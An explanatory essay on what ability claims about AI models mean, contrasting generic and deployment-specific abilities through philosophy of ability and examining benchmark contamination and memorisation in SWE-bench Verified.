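# Generic and deployment-specific ability claims about AI models, and the ecological validity of capability evaluations

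## What is the difference between a generic and a specific ability?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, outside researchers run them to compare models, and governments increasingly ask to see the results. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and usually produce a single number. People then turn that number into an ability claim, a sentence that says what the model "can" or "is able to" do, such as "the model can pass the bar exam" or "it can write working malware." Philosophers were debating what ability claims mean long before anyone made them about language models, and much of their work applies to these newer claims.

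Suppose a model correctly sorts 940 of a developer's 1,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The developer writes that the model can tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one. The owner of a cinema-booking app reads this and concludes that the model can do so in the app. But the app's users write comments of five or six words, with spelling mistakes, and many of the comments are about the seats. The app also puts each comment inside an instruction the owner wrote and limits the answer to one word. A model with the developer's score could therefore do badly in the app, while one with a much worse score could do well if the comments happen to be easy. Evaluators use the term ecological validity for how closely a test resembles the setting to which someone applies its result. The owner's conclusion depends on it far more than the developer's does.

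### What goes into an ability claim

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies the philosophy of ability to machine learning. Its running example is Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

The natural way to test whether Kevin can spot a forged Ming vase is to collect some vases, a few of them fake, and ask him about each. Each vase is a query, meaning one instance of the task. The success condition is that his answer matches what the testers already know about the vase. The choice of vases and the success condition together make up the operationalisation, which turns "can spot a forgery" into something testable. A different operationalisation would be to ask Kevin to list the features that give a forgery away, without showing him any vases. Using only Yuan dynasty vases would be a poor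 choice, because Kevin's successes would then be evidence that he can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

The background conditions are everything besides Kevin and the vase that affects his answer, such as how good the light is, how long he may look at each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze.

A model's ability has the same parts. For the ability to add two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the output matches their sum. Somebody has to turn the pair into text before a language model can read it, perhaps as "What is 23 + 34?" or as a longer request, and Harding and Sharadin count the procedure for doing so among the background conditions. The procedure matters because one query can produce many different inputs, and a model may get one of them right and another wrong.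 A success condition could instead concern the network's internal processing, for example by requiring that it represent some property of the input while it works on the query.

One vase proves little, since Kevin may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every piece of its output at random. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of answering any question correctly, but nobody would therefore say it can do arithmetic. Ability requires reliable success over a range of queries. A single failure also proves little, because a model may miss one item due to an unlucky random sample, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misread the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

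Even a long run of failures leaves room for doubt, because Kevin may be a real expert who did the whole test in a dim room while distracted. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, separate competence, which is what Kevin has in his head, from performance, which is what he manages to do in a particular setting. Harding and Sharadin complain, with good reason, that evaluators of models regularly conflate the two. Models often score higher when the prompt shows a few solved examples or tells the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Changing how the software picks words from the model's output can also raise a score. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers got a significant improvement just by splitting the input text differently. None of these changes alters the network, so it would be strange to say that it gained an ability when the prompt got longer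 and lost it when the prompt got shorter again.

The drawback of talking this way is that competence can't be observed directly, so a developer whose model keeps failing can always blame the test conditions. Harding and Sharadin limit this excuse with a conditional analysis, on which a model has an ability only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* instead defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, without assuming any hidden competence. This definition is probably enough for the paper's purpose, which is to help engineers decide what training data to add next, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the model would do under a prompt that nobody has tried.

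### The model and the deployed system

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, which amounts to identifying it with the function that the trained network computes. That function takes a list of tokens, or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. To hold a conversation, it also needs a tokeniser to cut the user's text into tokens and a sampling procedure to turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token. Commercial developers then add other components, such as a hidden system prompt, filters on inputs and outputs, tools that the model can call, or an outside program that runs the code it writes. Users often cannot see any of this.

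On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model is the trained network. A deployed system is the network together with everything its developer serves with it, and these additions count as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin admit that the line is largely a convention, and that machine-learning researchers may find it odd to leave out the tokeniser, since the network trained with one particular tokeniser from the start. Their rule of thumb is that whatever evaluators hold constant in every test of a model may as well count as part of the model, and evaluators do vary tokenisers. The rule also implies that when an elaborate product chains many calls to a network together, at some point it makes more sense to treat the whole chain as a new model. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing network a little further, produces a new model in any case, because it changes the parameters.

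Whether an ability claim is true can depend on whether it is about a model or a system built around that model. A model on its own cannot look up this morning's train times, but a system that pairs it with a search tool can. Rewriting the system prompt changes the system without changing the model, so earlier test results for the system may no longer hold.

Some philosophers would object that neither a network nor a product has any abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) reserves the word for powers that relate an agent to an action, so a glass has a disposition to break but no ability to. Harding and Sharadin decline to settle whether models are agents, and note that people speak of what enzymes or particle detectors are "able" to do. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) offers a way to make sense of such talk, using the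 example of a lift that is able to carry 3,000 pounds. The lift does not try to do anything, but the sentence is true because a normal person who loads the lift and presses the button will get it to carry that weight. A reader who is uneasy about crediting a network with abilities can understand every claim about models in the same way, as a claim about what happens when a normal user sets the network a task.

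### With a racquet and without one

A trained tennis player at the service line, with ball and racquet in hand, has everything she needs to serve. Another player with the same training is miles from any court and has no racquet. Both can serve in one sense, but in another sense only the first can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ability they share the general ability to serve, and the ability only the first player has the specific ability. It traces the distinction to Tony Honoré in 1964 and Alfred Mele in 2003. Mele wrote that he could golf, but not just then, because he was in his office, which was too small for a golf course.

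Mandelkern and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In their sense, a specific ability claim concerns an action at a particular time, such as the claim that Louise is able to pick Roger up from work today. A generic claim concerns an action with no particular time attached, such as "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue". Harding and Sharadin adopt this distinction in a footnote, using the example of a baseball player called Jian. The claim that Jian can hit a home run is generic, while the claim that he can hit one "on the next pitch" may be called occasion-specific. They set occasion-specific claims aside because hardly anybody who evaluates a model cares only about its next response.

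The same sentence can often describe either a generic or a specific ability. Suppose the basketball player Stephen Curry is lining up a difficult three-pointer and a spectator says "Curry can make this shot". If she means this kind of shot, Mandelkern and colleagues hold that her remark is true as long as Curry would make it in a suitable proportion of normal cases, and half may be enough if the shot is hard enough. They compare the sentence "rats carry bubonic plague", which people accept although most rats don't carry it. If she means this particular shot, right now, a high average isn't enough to make her remark true. If Curry turns out to be too tired to get away from his defender, he was not able to make the shot.

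On the generic reading, an ability claim therefore implies an unstated success rate, which varies with the ability. People expect someone who "can walk" to succeed much more often than someone who "can score from the halfway line". An announcement that a model can fix software bugs also implies a success rate, and two readers may well assume different rates.

### Three contrasts behind the word "general"

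The terms "general" and "specific" are used for at least three separate contrasts, and writers on ability have sometimes switched from one to another without noticing.

The tennis players differ in opportunity. The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" may mean that someone has an ability, an opportunity to act, or both. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) adds that "able" is used the same way. For example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he could never fill in the form. An ability is general in this sense when having it implies nothing about where its owner is.

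The range of circumstances relevant to an ability is distinct from the opportunity to use it, as Kittle illustrates with four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while listening to one particular song, to which he has fitted an elaborate imaginary building where he stores the cards. Mary needs heavy metal of any kind, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music at all. None of them can do it in silence. In a silent room, all four lack the opportunity, yet their abilities still differ, so the difference cannot be one of opportunity. Their abilities differ in the set of circumstances against which one would check whether the person has the ability, which Kittle calls the ability's definitional circumstances. Margot's set is wide, while Marvin's is about as narrow as it could be.

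The example also weakens the idea that every ability comes with its own normal conditions. The normal conditions for memorising cards, if there are any, are presumably those of official memory competitions, which usually take place in near silence. By that standard, none of the four can memorise a pack, which is plainly wrong. The breadth of an ability is also a matter of degree, since Mary's is broader than Marvin's but narrower than Margot's.

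Finally, Kadri Vihvelin, whose 2013 book on free will is the subject of Clarke's critical study *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, distinguishes "narrow" from "wide" abilities. Someone has the narrow ability to play the guitar if she knows how to play and her mind and body are in a state to use that knowledge. Two people who were exact internal duplicates would therefore have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also requires friendly surroundings. Someone with perfect technique lacks the wide ability if the only guitar is in a cupboard that will not open, or if a bully will tackle her as soon as she reaches for it.

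Vihvelin's labels are unfortunate because a "narrow" ability can cover a very wide range of circumstances, so "internal" is a safer word. Internal abilities also differ from the general abilities of the tennis players. Clarke notes that, on Vihvelin's own account, a pianist with broken fingers keeps the general ability to play, since she has not forgotten how, but loses the internal ability until her fingers heal.

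Internal duplicates, which for people are only a thought experiment, are common among AI models. Two companies that serve the same trained network are running duplicates, so both copies have the same internal abilities. If one company's product can draft a contract and the other's cannot, the difference must come from what the companies built around the network or from what their users ask of it.

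### Which contrast a deployment claim needs

The cinema app owner's claim that the model can sort reviews in the app is not a specific ability claim if "specific" means occasion-specific. The owner means it to hold next month as well, over thousands of comments, and it stays true on a night when the app is down for maintenance and the model has no opportunity to sort anything. The closest of the philosophers' cases is Marvin with his one song. His ability covers a very narrow range of circumstances but is not tied to any occasion. A deployment-specific ability is of this kind, with the product's queries and background conditions in place of the song.

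Harding and Sharadin imagine a Kevin who cannot spot forgeries but has memorised which vases in a particular set are genuine. An auctioneer could reasonably employ him if he were only ever shown vases from that set. Similarly, a model that repeats its training data could be good enough for a product that never received a new query. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such cases involve a deployment-specific ability without the general one, which seems right. But they call this a specific ability in the terminology of Mandelkern and colleagues, where "specific" means that the action is tied to a particular time. Kevin's job at the auction house may last for years, so their own term, "deployment-specific", is better.

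Kittle argues that even very narrow abilities count as abilities, using the example of Dan, a nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight roads, in good weather, with no traffic. Jacob has some heavy boxes to move down a wide, straight road tomorrow, a quiet and sunny Sunday. Dan can truthfully offer to help, while their friend Mieko, who has never even sat in a car, cannot. Dan's narrow ability is a real difference between them, and the only one that matters for Jacob's purposes. A company with one modest, predictable task is in much the same position as Jacob, and does not need a model that can also handle conditions outside that task.

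One of Kittle's referees raised a harder objection. If an ability can be defined by any set of conditions, then a mediocre club player is able to beat a grand slam champion at tennis, provided that the champion is under anaesthetic, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle replies that the club player does have that ability, but that it isn't the ability to beat a grand slam champion. This is a reasonable reply as philosophy, but it should make readers of AI announcements cautious. With enough freedom to choose the conditions, a developer can find some under which "our model can do X" is true for almost any X. If the developer then leaves those conditions out, the claim becomes false, just as it would be false to say that the club player can beat a healthy champion.

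Having a wide or narrow ability does not always imply having the other. Dina, another of Kittle's drivers, can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, so it seems to follow that she can drive on narrow, icy roads, and that she can drive. The inference works only because ice and wind make driving harder. Dan's conditions make it easier, so his ability does not imply that he can drive on ordinary roads. Kittle also discusses Ann Whittle's case of Sally, who sings very well but freezes in front of her aunt. Sally's broad ability guarantees that she can sing in some narrower circumstances, but not in any particular ones, and a deployment is always a particular set of circumstances. So a high score on a difficult benchmark supports a claim about a product if the product's task is easier in every respect that affects the model's performance. Difficult exam questions and misspelt comments about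 cinema seats are hard in different ways, so a model that handles the questions could still fail on the comments.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes write the range of circumstances straight into their definitions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is a measurable behaviour of a model M relative to a distribution Q of queries and a distribution P of prompts. With m as the score for one query in one prompt, the average score has to reach a baseline τ:

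$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \;\geq\; \tau$$

The definition also requires that the average be significantly above the baseline, and that it remain so when the wording of queries and prompts changes slightly. The formula has no term for time, so it cannot express an occasion-specific ability. It can express either of the claims about the film reviews. If Q covers reviews of every sort and P covers many ways of asking, the formula expresses a claim about the model in general. It describes something very close to a deployment-specific ability if Q matches the comments that the app's users send and P contains only the instruction that the app's owner wrote.

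The notation, however, has no symbol for tools, filters and sampling settings, although these often distinguish one product from another. An average can also hide consistent failure on one kind of input. For example, a model that handles 95 of every 100 comments but fails on every comment in Welsh may easily clear the baseline.

Evaluators need the range contrast most, because it separates the developer's claim from the app owner's. The contrast between internal make-up and surroundings matters when someone asks whether the network or the product caused a failure, or what would happen if the same network were put into a different product. Opportunity matters least often, but an investigator might need it after an accident to establish whether a system could have sent a certain payment at three o'clock, when the banking tool was offline.

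### Is general ability just specific ability plus "generally"?

Philosophers disagree about how general and specific abilities are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two approaches. One explains a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity to exercise it. The other explains a general ability as having the specific ability across some range of circumstances.

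Mandelkern and colleagues explain generic ability in terms of specific ability. On their account, Louise has the specific ability to pick Roger up today if there is some action practically available to her such that, if she tried it, she would pick him up today. For generic ability, they suppose that the sentence contains a silent operator, GEN, which means roughly "generally". GEN applies to a sentence whose time is left open, and the result is true if that sentence holds in a suitable proportion of normal situations. So "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue" means that in enough normal situations, there is something Mary could try such that, if she tried it, she would touch her nose with her tongue.

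The proposal needs only one meaning of "can". It also explains the old puzzle of why "John can speak Greek" may mean either that John is fluent or merely that he, unlike an ape, could learn. On the fluent reading, GEN is outside the "can", and the sentence means that in most normal situations John could do something that would amount to speaking Greek. On the learning reading, GEN is inside, and the sentence means that John could do something now, such as taking lessons, after which he would normally speak Greek.

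Schwarz (2024), in *General ability as generic ability?*, finds it improbable that a general ability claim is just a specific ability claim with "generally" (GEN) in front. His counterexample is a pianist locked in a cell with no piano, who can play the piano in the general sense but not in the specific sense. The specific sense requires that both her internal state and her external circumstances allow her to play, so adding "generally" implies that her circumstances generally include a working piano. But a pianist who spends most of her life away from pianos can still play in the general sense. To give the right result, GEN would have to hold the pianist's training fixed while ignoring the absence of a piano, and Schwarz sees nothing in the meaning of "generally" that could distinguish the two.

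Mandelkern and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They say that what counts as a normal situation depends on the context and the action. When somebody says that George can make great ratatouille, the normal situations are only those in which George has the ingredients and the tools. They don't consider this restriction an ad hoc rule for "can", because the sentence "George makes great ratatouille" needs it too.

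Schwarz disputes the parallel. "George makes great ratatouille" can be true even if George has vegetables, a pot and a stove on most evenings and hardly ever makes the dish. The sentence means that when George makes ratatouille, it is normally great. The restriction to those occasions comes from the stress on "great", as in "George always makes great ratatouille", and not from whether the preconditions for cooking are in place. Schwarz also argues that "It is feasible for her to play the piano" means roughly the same as the specific reading of "She can play the piano", so a silent GEN should be able to give it a general reading too. It does not seem to have one, because playing is not feasible for the pianist in the cell.

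Schwarz has the stronger argument about ratatouille, but it shows only that the account lacks an independent reason for GEN to pick out the situations in which George has his ingredients. It does not show that the truth conditions are wrong. If GEN does pick out those situations, "George can make great ratatouille" is true exactly when it should be, because "can" concerns only what would happen if George tried. Mandelkern and colleagues also say that they have no particular commitment to this way of spelling out GEN.

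Evaluators don't need to settle the grammar of "can", but the dispute shows how much depended on the word "normal". Everybody knows what counts as normal in the ratatouille example, but there is no such shared understanding of normal use for a language model. It might be a chat window, a programming tool that calls the model hundreds of times an hour, or an insurance company's help page with a four-page system prompt. Kittle's approach makes the circumstances an explicit part of the ability, which is less elegant than a silent operator but much easier to put into practice.

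### Masked abilities

Suppose a woman can break the vase on her desk by dropping it. Someone then packs the vase in bubble wrap that she can't remove. According to Mandelkern and colleagues, it would now be false for her to say "I can break this vase right now by dropping it", but still true for her to say "I can break the vase", since under normal circumstances there would be no bubble wrap. The bubble wrap masks her ability, which means that she still has the ability but something in her surroundings stops her from exercising it.

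The idea of masking comes from work on dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass filled with styrofoam packing is still fragile, even though it will survive a knock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with finking, in which a glass would turn to steel just as someone was about to strike it. Packing masks the fragility by preventing the break without changing the glass, whereas a fink removes the fragility before the blow lands. Harding and Sharadin apply masking to models. A network behind a perfect content filter would keep its generic ability to produce harmful text but lack the deployment-specific one. The distinction matters in practice because a masked ability becomes usable as soon as somebody removes the mask, without further training.

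Masks are harder to tell apart from plain limits than the vase example suggests. Vihvelin's account checks dispositions only in "test cases", situations free of masks and anything else that would mislead. Clarke objects that one must already understand a disposition to say what would mask it, and that the possible masks are endless and need have nothing else in common. The same problem arises with a model that solves a kind of puzzle only when the prompt contains a solved example. One evaluator may say that the model has a broad ability, which bare prompts mask. Another may say that it has a narrow ability to solve such puzzles after seeing an example. Marvin fails to memorise cards nearly everywhere and succeeds with one song, so nobody is tempted to say that silence masks his ability. The woman with the vase would succeed nearly everywhere and fails because of one layer of plastic. An evaluator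 can find out where a model lies between these two cases only by changing the surroundings many times and counting how often it succeeds.

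## How can each kind of claim be tested on a model?

To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, most evaluators would try a few prompts, keep the best one and count the right answers. Harding and Sharadin think this habit reflects a definition of ability that machine-learning researchers rarely state. On this definition, which they call the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries. It then follows, rightly it seems, that a bad score under one prompt proves little, since another prompt may work. But the definition also counts any reliable success as ability, and a model can succeed reliably without having the ability.

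### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Luck is the easier problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, defines a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it reaches some threshold δ, which excludes luck. Repeating the test rules out luck but not memory, since the Kevin who has memorised a set of Ming vases will be right about them every time. Repetition also doesn't help if he is sorting the vases by how battered they look and the forgeries in the collection happen to be the battered ones.

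Harding and Sharadin give a real example of this last problem. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers found that three crude rules explained most of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. That rule often gives the right answer, but it also implies that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". When the researchers wrote new examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

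A prompt can produce the same effect. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. This prompt would give the wrong answer for 23 + 35, so it does not satisfy the orthodox definition. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule for turning a query into text, and a rule could put the right number into the instruction every time. A model that can only copy would then score full marks for addition.

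### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin's remedy is a conditional analysis, on which a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions in which, across queries, it reliably does X when it "tries" to. By "tries", they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at doing X, without implying that the model has intentions or a will. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition in its guide to what evaluations measure.

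A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been slightly different. An evaluator can therefore test whether an output was an attempt at addition by changing the input. If the model is adding, its output should change when the query changes (a relevant change) and stay the same when the text changes but the query doesn't (an irrelevant change).

A model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt starts with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model is not adding in that case.

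Harding and Sharadin also consider a user who tells the model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60. The model happens to give 57, the correct answer to an addition problem. An irrelevant change, such as writing "plus" for "+", can reveal that the model isn't adding, because it will probably produce a different number. If it picks evenly from the whole numbers 50 to 60, it has a one in eleven chance of giving 57 again. With three rewordings, the chance that it gives 57 every time falls to about one in 1,300.

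The evaluator can test the rival explanation in the same way. If the model was repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 61 should change the answer to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should not change the answer.

A model can pass the test with wrong answers. One that never carries the 1 when adding will answer 52 to 27 + 35, however the evaluator words the question, and will give different answers to different sums. It is trying to add and failing, and that kind of failure is evidence against the ability.

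The full protocol has five steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it does not.

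The verdict in step 5 is more reliable when more outputs survive step 4. Getting 390 of 400 sums right is much stronger evidence of an ability than getting 12 of 12 right after the evaluator has discarded 988 outputs. Success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but a long series of failures never quite establishes that it is missing, because nobody can try every prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest a small amount of fine-tuning as a practical alternative to an endless search. If very little extra training brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already.

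### What changes for a deployment

The same protocol can test a claim about one product, with three changes. First, the evaluator takes queries from the product, in the proportions in which they occur there, and decides how accurate an answer must be to count as a success. Second, she holds constant whatever the developer fixes, which for a commercial chatbot is usually everything except the user's wording. Third, in the test for trying, she varies the input only in ways that could occur in the product. For example, if everyone who uses the cinema app writes in English, it does not matter how the model would respond to the same comments in Finnish.

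Both claims can take the form of a limit on an error rate. Let fail(*q*, *B*) mean that the model's output for query *q* under conditions *B* misses the success condition, and let try(*q*, *B*) mean that the output passes the test for trying. *Q* is the query distribution and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. The generic claim is then

$$\exists B:\quad \Pr_{q \sim Q}\,[\,\mathrm{fail}(q,B) \mid \mathrm{try}(q,B)\,] \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

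In words, there are some conditions under which the model rarely fails when it tries. For the deployment-specific claim, a subscript *D* marks whatever comes from the deployment, and the curly 𝓑 stands for the set of conditions that can occur there:

$$\forall B \in \mathcal{B}_D:\quad \Pr_{q \sim Q_D}\,[\,\mathrm{fail}_D(q,B)\,] \;\leq\; \varepsilon_D$$

The second formula departs from Harding and Sharadin in two places. Their protocol, taken literally, would still require only that *some* suitable conditions exist within the deployment, while the formula uses "every". This makes no difference for the cinema app, because the owner wrote its only prompt. It matters for a chatbot, because a product that works only for customers who happen on the right wording does not really work. "Every" is too strict, since some customer will type nonsense, so in practice an evaluator would average over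 wordings or leave a few out.

The second formula also drops the condition that the model tries. Suppose the app sends the model 1,000 comments. The model thanks the customer for 200 of them instead of sorting them, and sorts 780 of the other 800 correctly. It fails in only 2.5 per cent of its attempts, but the owner gets nothing usable for 22 per cent of the comments. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this in a footnote and recommend measuring and reporting how often a model tries.

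The deployment formula loses less than one might expect by omitting the test of whether the model is trying. If every permitted change to a query produces another query from the same product, a model that reliably answers them all correctly will pass most of that test anyway.

### A model that has memorised its queries

Suppose a café uses a model to add up orders of two items. The menu has 12 items at different whole-number prices between 10 and 99, including one at 23 and another at 34. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but the café's orders can produce only 12 × 12 = 144 of them. The model has memorised those 144 totals and cannot add. For any other pair, it gives the total of the most similar order it has memorised.

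The model makes no errors in the café, so the deployment-specific claim is true at any error tolerance. The generic claim is false because the model fails the test for trying when an evaluator changes 23 to 24 and the answer stays at 57. Harding and Sharadin's restriction on the permitted changes explains why this failure doesn't matter to the café, where nothing on the menu costs 24.

The owner's claim is true, but it may stop being true on the day she raises a price. She cannot tell this from her own records, because a model that could add would have produced exactly the same ones. A buyer with a narrow task therefore has a reason to care about the generic claim too.

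A model can have an ability even if it relies on memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say he could spot forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers. Most adults likewise know seven times eight without working it out.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

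Evaluators call a benchmark contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, is probably the best-known case. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it cannot see. The human programmer's original repair, known as the gold patch, is public, and developers often train models on public code.

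OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the Django web framework introduced it.

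OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they could recall. The three were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed line of one gold patch from the problem's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment that the gold patch had deleted.

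Faulty tests made such memories more useful. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a complete test as one that passes every output meeting the intended goal, and many tests in SWE-bench Verified are not complete. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a good programmer who has never seen the gold patch will almost certainly fail, while a model that remembers the patch can pass.

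To the extent that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified comes from remembered patches, it supports neither a generic nor a deployment-specific claim. A contaminated score did support a deployment-specific claim in the café, because the café gets the same orders every day. But a software project that has repaired a bug does not need the same repair again, and hardly any deployment consists of the benchmark's problems.

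OpenAI's examples show that models remember some of the problems, but not how much of a typical score depends on memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring this by changing only details that should be irrelevant, which amounts to half of the test for trying. They reworded the descriptions, renamed each project's own files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug, all without changing what the code does. A class called "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". A model that works from the code it is given should do about as well on the disguised projects as on the originals.

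| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The last row is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. All four models scored lower on the disguised problems, but each kept most of its original score.

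The effect depended on the kind of disguise. Rewording the description did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 percentage points, while renaming alone lowered each of the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. An evaluator who had only reworded the question, as in the addition example, would have found almost no effect. Harding and Sharadin report a referee's worry that nobody knows how much rewording it takes to avoid memorised data, and these results suggest that the worry is justified.

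The disguise might simply have made the problems harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) with or without the disguise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five problems, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions the model took is more convincing, because the disguise increased it by 76 per cent on the old problems but by only 8 per cent on the new ones.

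A company that maintains a Django website will never rename all of Django's classes, so a model's familiarity with the real names is an advantage in that deployment. Unlike a remembered answer, this familiarity will also help with next month's bugs. The drop in the table counts against the claim that the models can repair unfamiliar code equally well, but it gives this company little reason to worry.

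In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed problems the model may have seen in training, rather than disguising them. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive fragments of a project's code, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the gold patch was still part of the project at the model's training cutoff. On problems of medium difficulty, removing the suspect problems cut the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries by more than 20 per cent of their original values. The loss shrank from 40 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise much better.

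That may be so, but the problems left after the filtering include some whose patches no longer appear in the code, and these could be unusual in other ways. The result is also compatible with the larger losses that Chen and colleagues found in some recent models, because a model can benefit from knowing a project even if the patch was never in its training data.

A simpler check is to compare the model's repair with the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer set of coding benchmarks, does this for its own tasks and finds that the successful repairs don't look like copies, but notes that this does not rule out memorisation. Wu and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable because a model may work out nearly the same patch from the description alone, or may have memorised the idea of a patch and write it differently.

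*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that remembered solutions will be identical and reasoned ones will vary. This could work for programs, which people can write in many ways, but not for addition, because a model that can add also gives the same answer every time.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

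### Is one good prompt enough?

The conditional analysis requires a model to succeed under only one set of background conditions. Suppose a model adds correctly when the prompt opens with a certain verse of Latin poetry, and fails with every other prompt. On this analysis, the model is able to add, provided its outputs after the verse pass the test for trying. That test rules out prompts that contain the answer, but it allows strange ones. Harding and Sharadin call such an ability generic, which is accurate in that the ability is not tied to a moment in time. But Mandelkern and colleagues, who supplied the term, require success in a suitable proportion of normal situations, and success with only one opening verse falls far short of that.

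Whether one working prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know whether a model can design a nerve agent should treat one as enough, because somebody may find it and share it. Someone choosing a model for an accounts department will take "the model can add" to mean that it can add when people ask in the usual ways.

Other definitions are stricter. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* requires a consistent pattern of behaviour. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning dispositions that show themselves in many ways, depending on the circumstances. They want evaluations to suit the domain in which a system works but still compare systems at the level of abilities. A model that needs the Latin verse would probably not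 qualify under either definition.

An evaluator can easily strengthen the formula for the generic claim by replacing "there are some conditions" with "in at least 90 per cent of the conditions in this set". She then has to describe the set, because "normal conditions" may not pick out anything definite, even for people. In Kittle's example, Mary needs heavy metal to memorise cards, while Marty needs classical music. The phrase is less likely still to pick out anything definite for a model.

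A prompt may also supply some of what the model needs to do a task. *From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes what a system has stored from assistance, which it defines as a change in the input that reduces the work needed or improves performance. Suppose a prompt explains column addition, including how to carry, and the model gets its sums right only with this explanation. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changes, so it passes the test for trying and counts as able to add. It would be more useful to report that the model can add when the prompt explains how.

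### Errors that look like non-attempts

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find an irrelevant change, because almost any change to a sentence affects its correct translation. Behavioural evidence is also never enough to establish for certain which explanation of an output is best, particularly when nobody can see how the model arrived at it.

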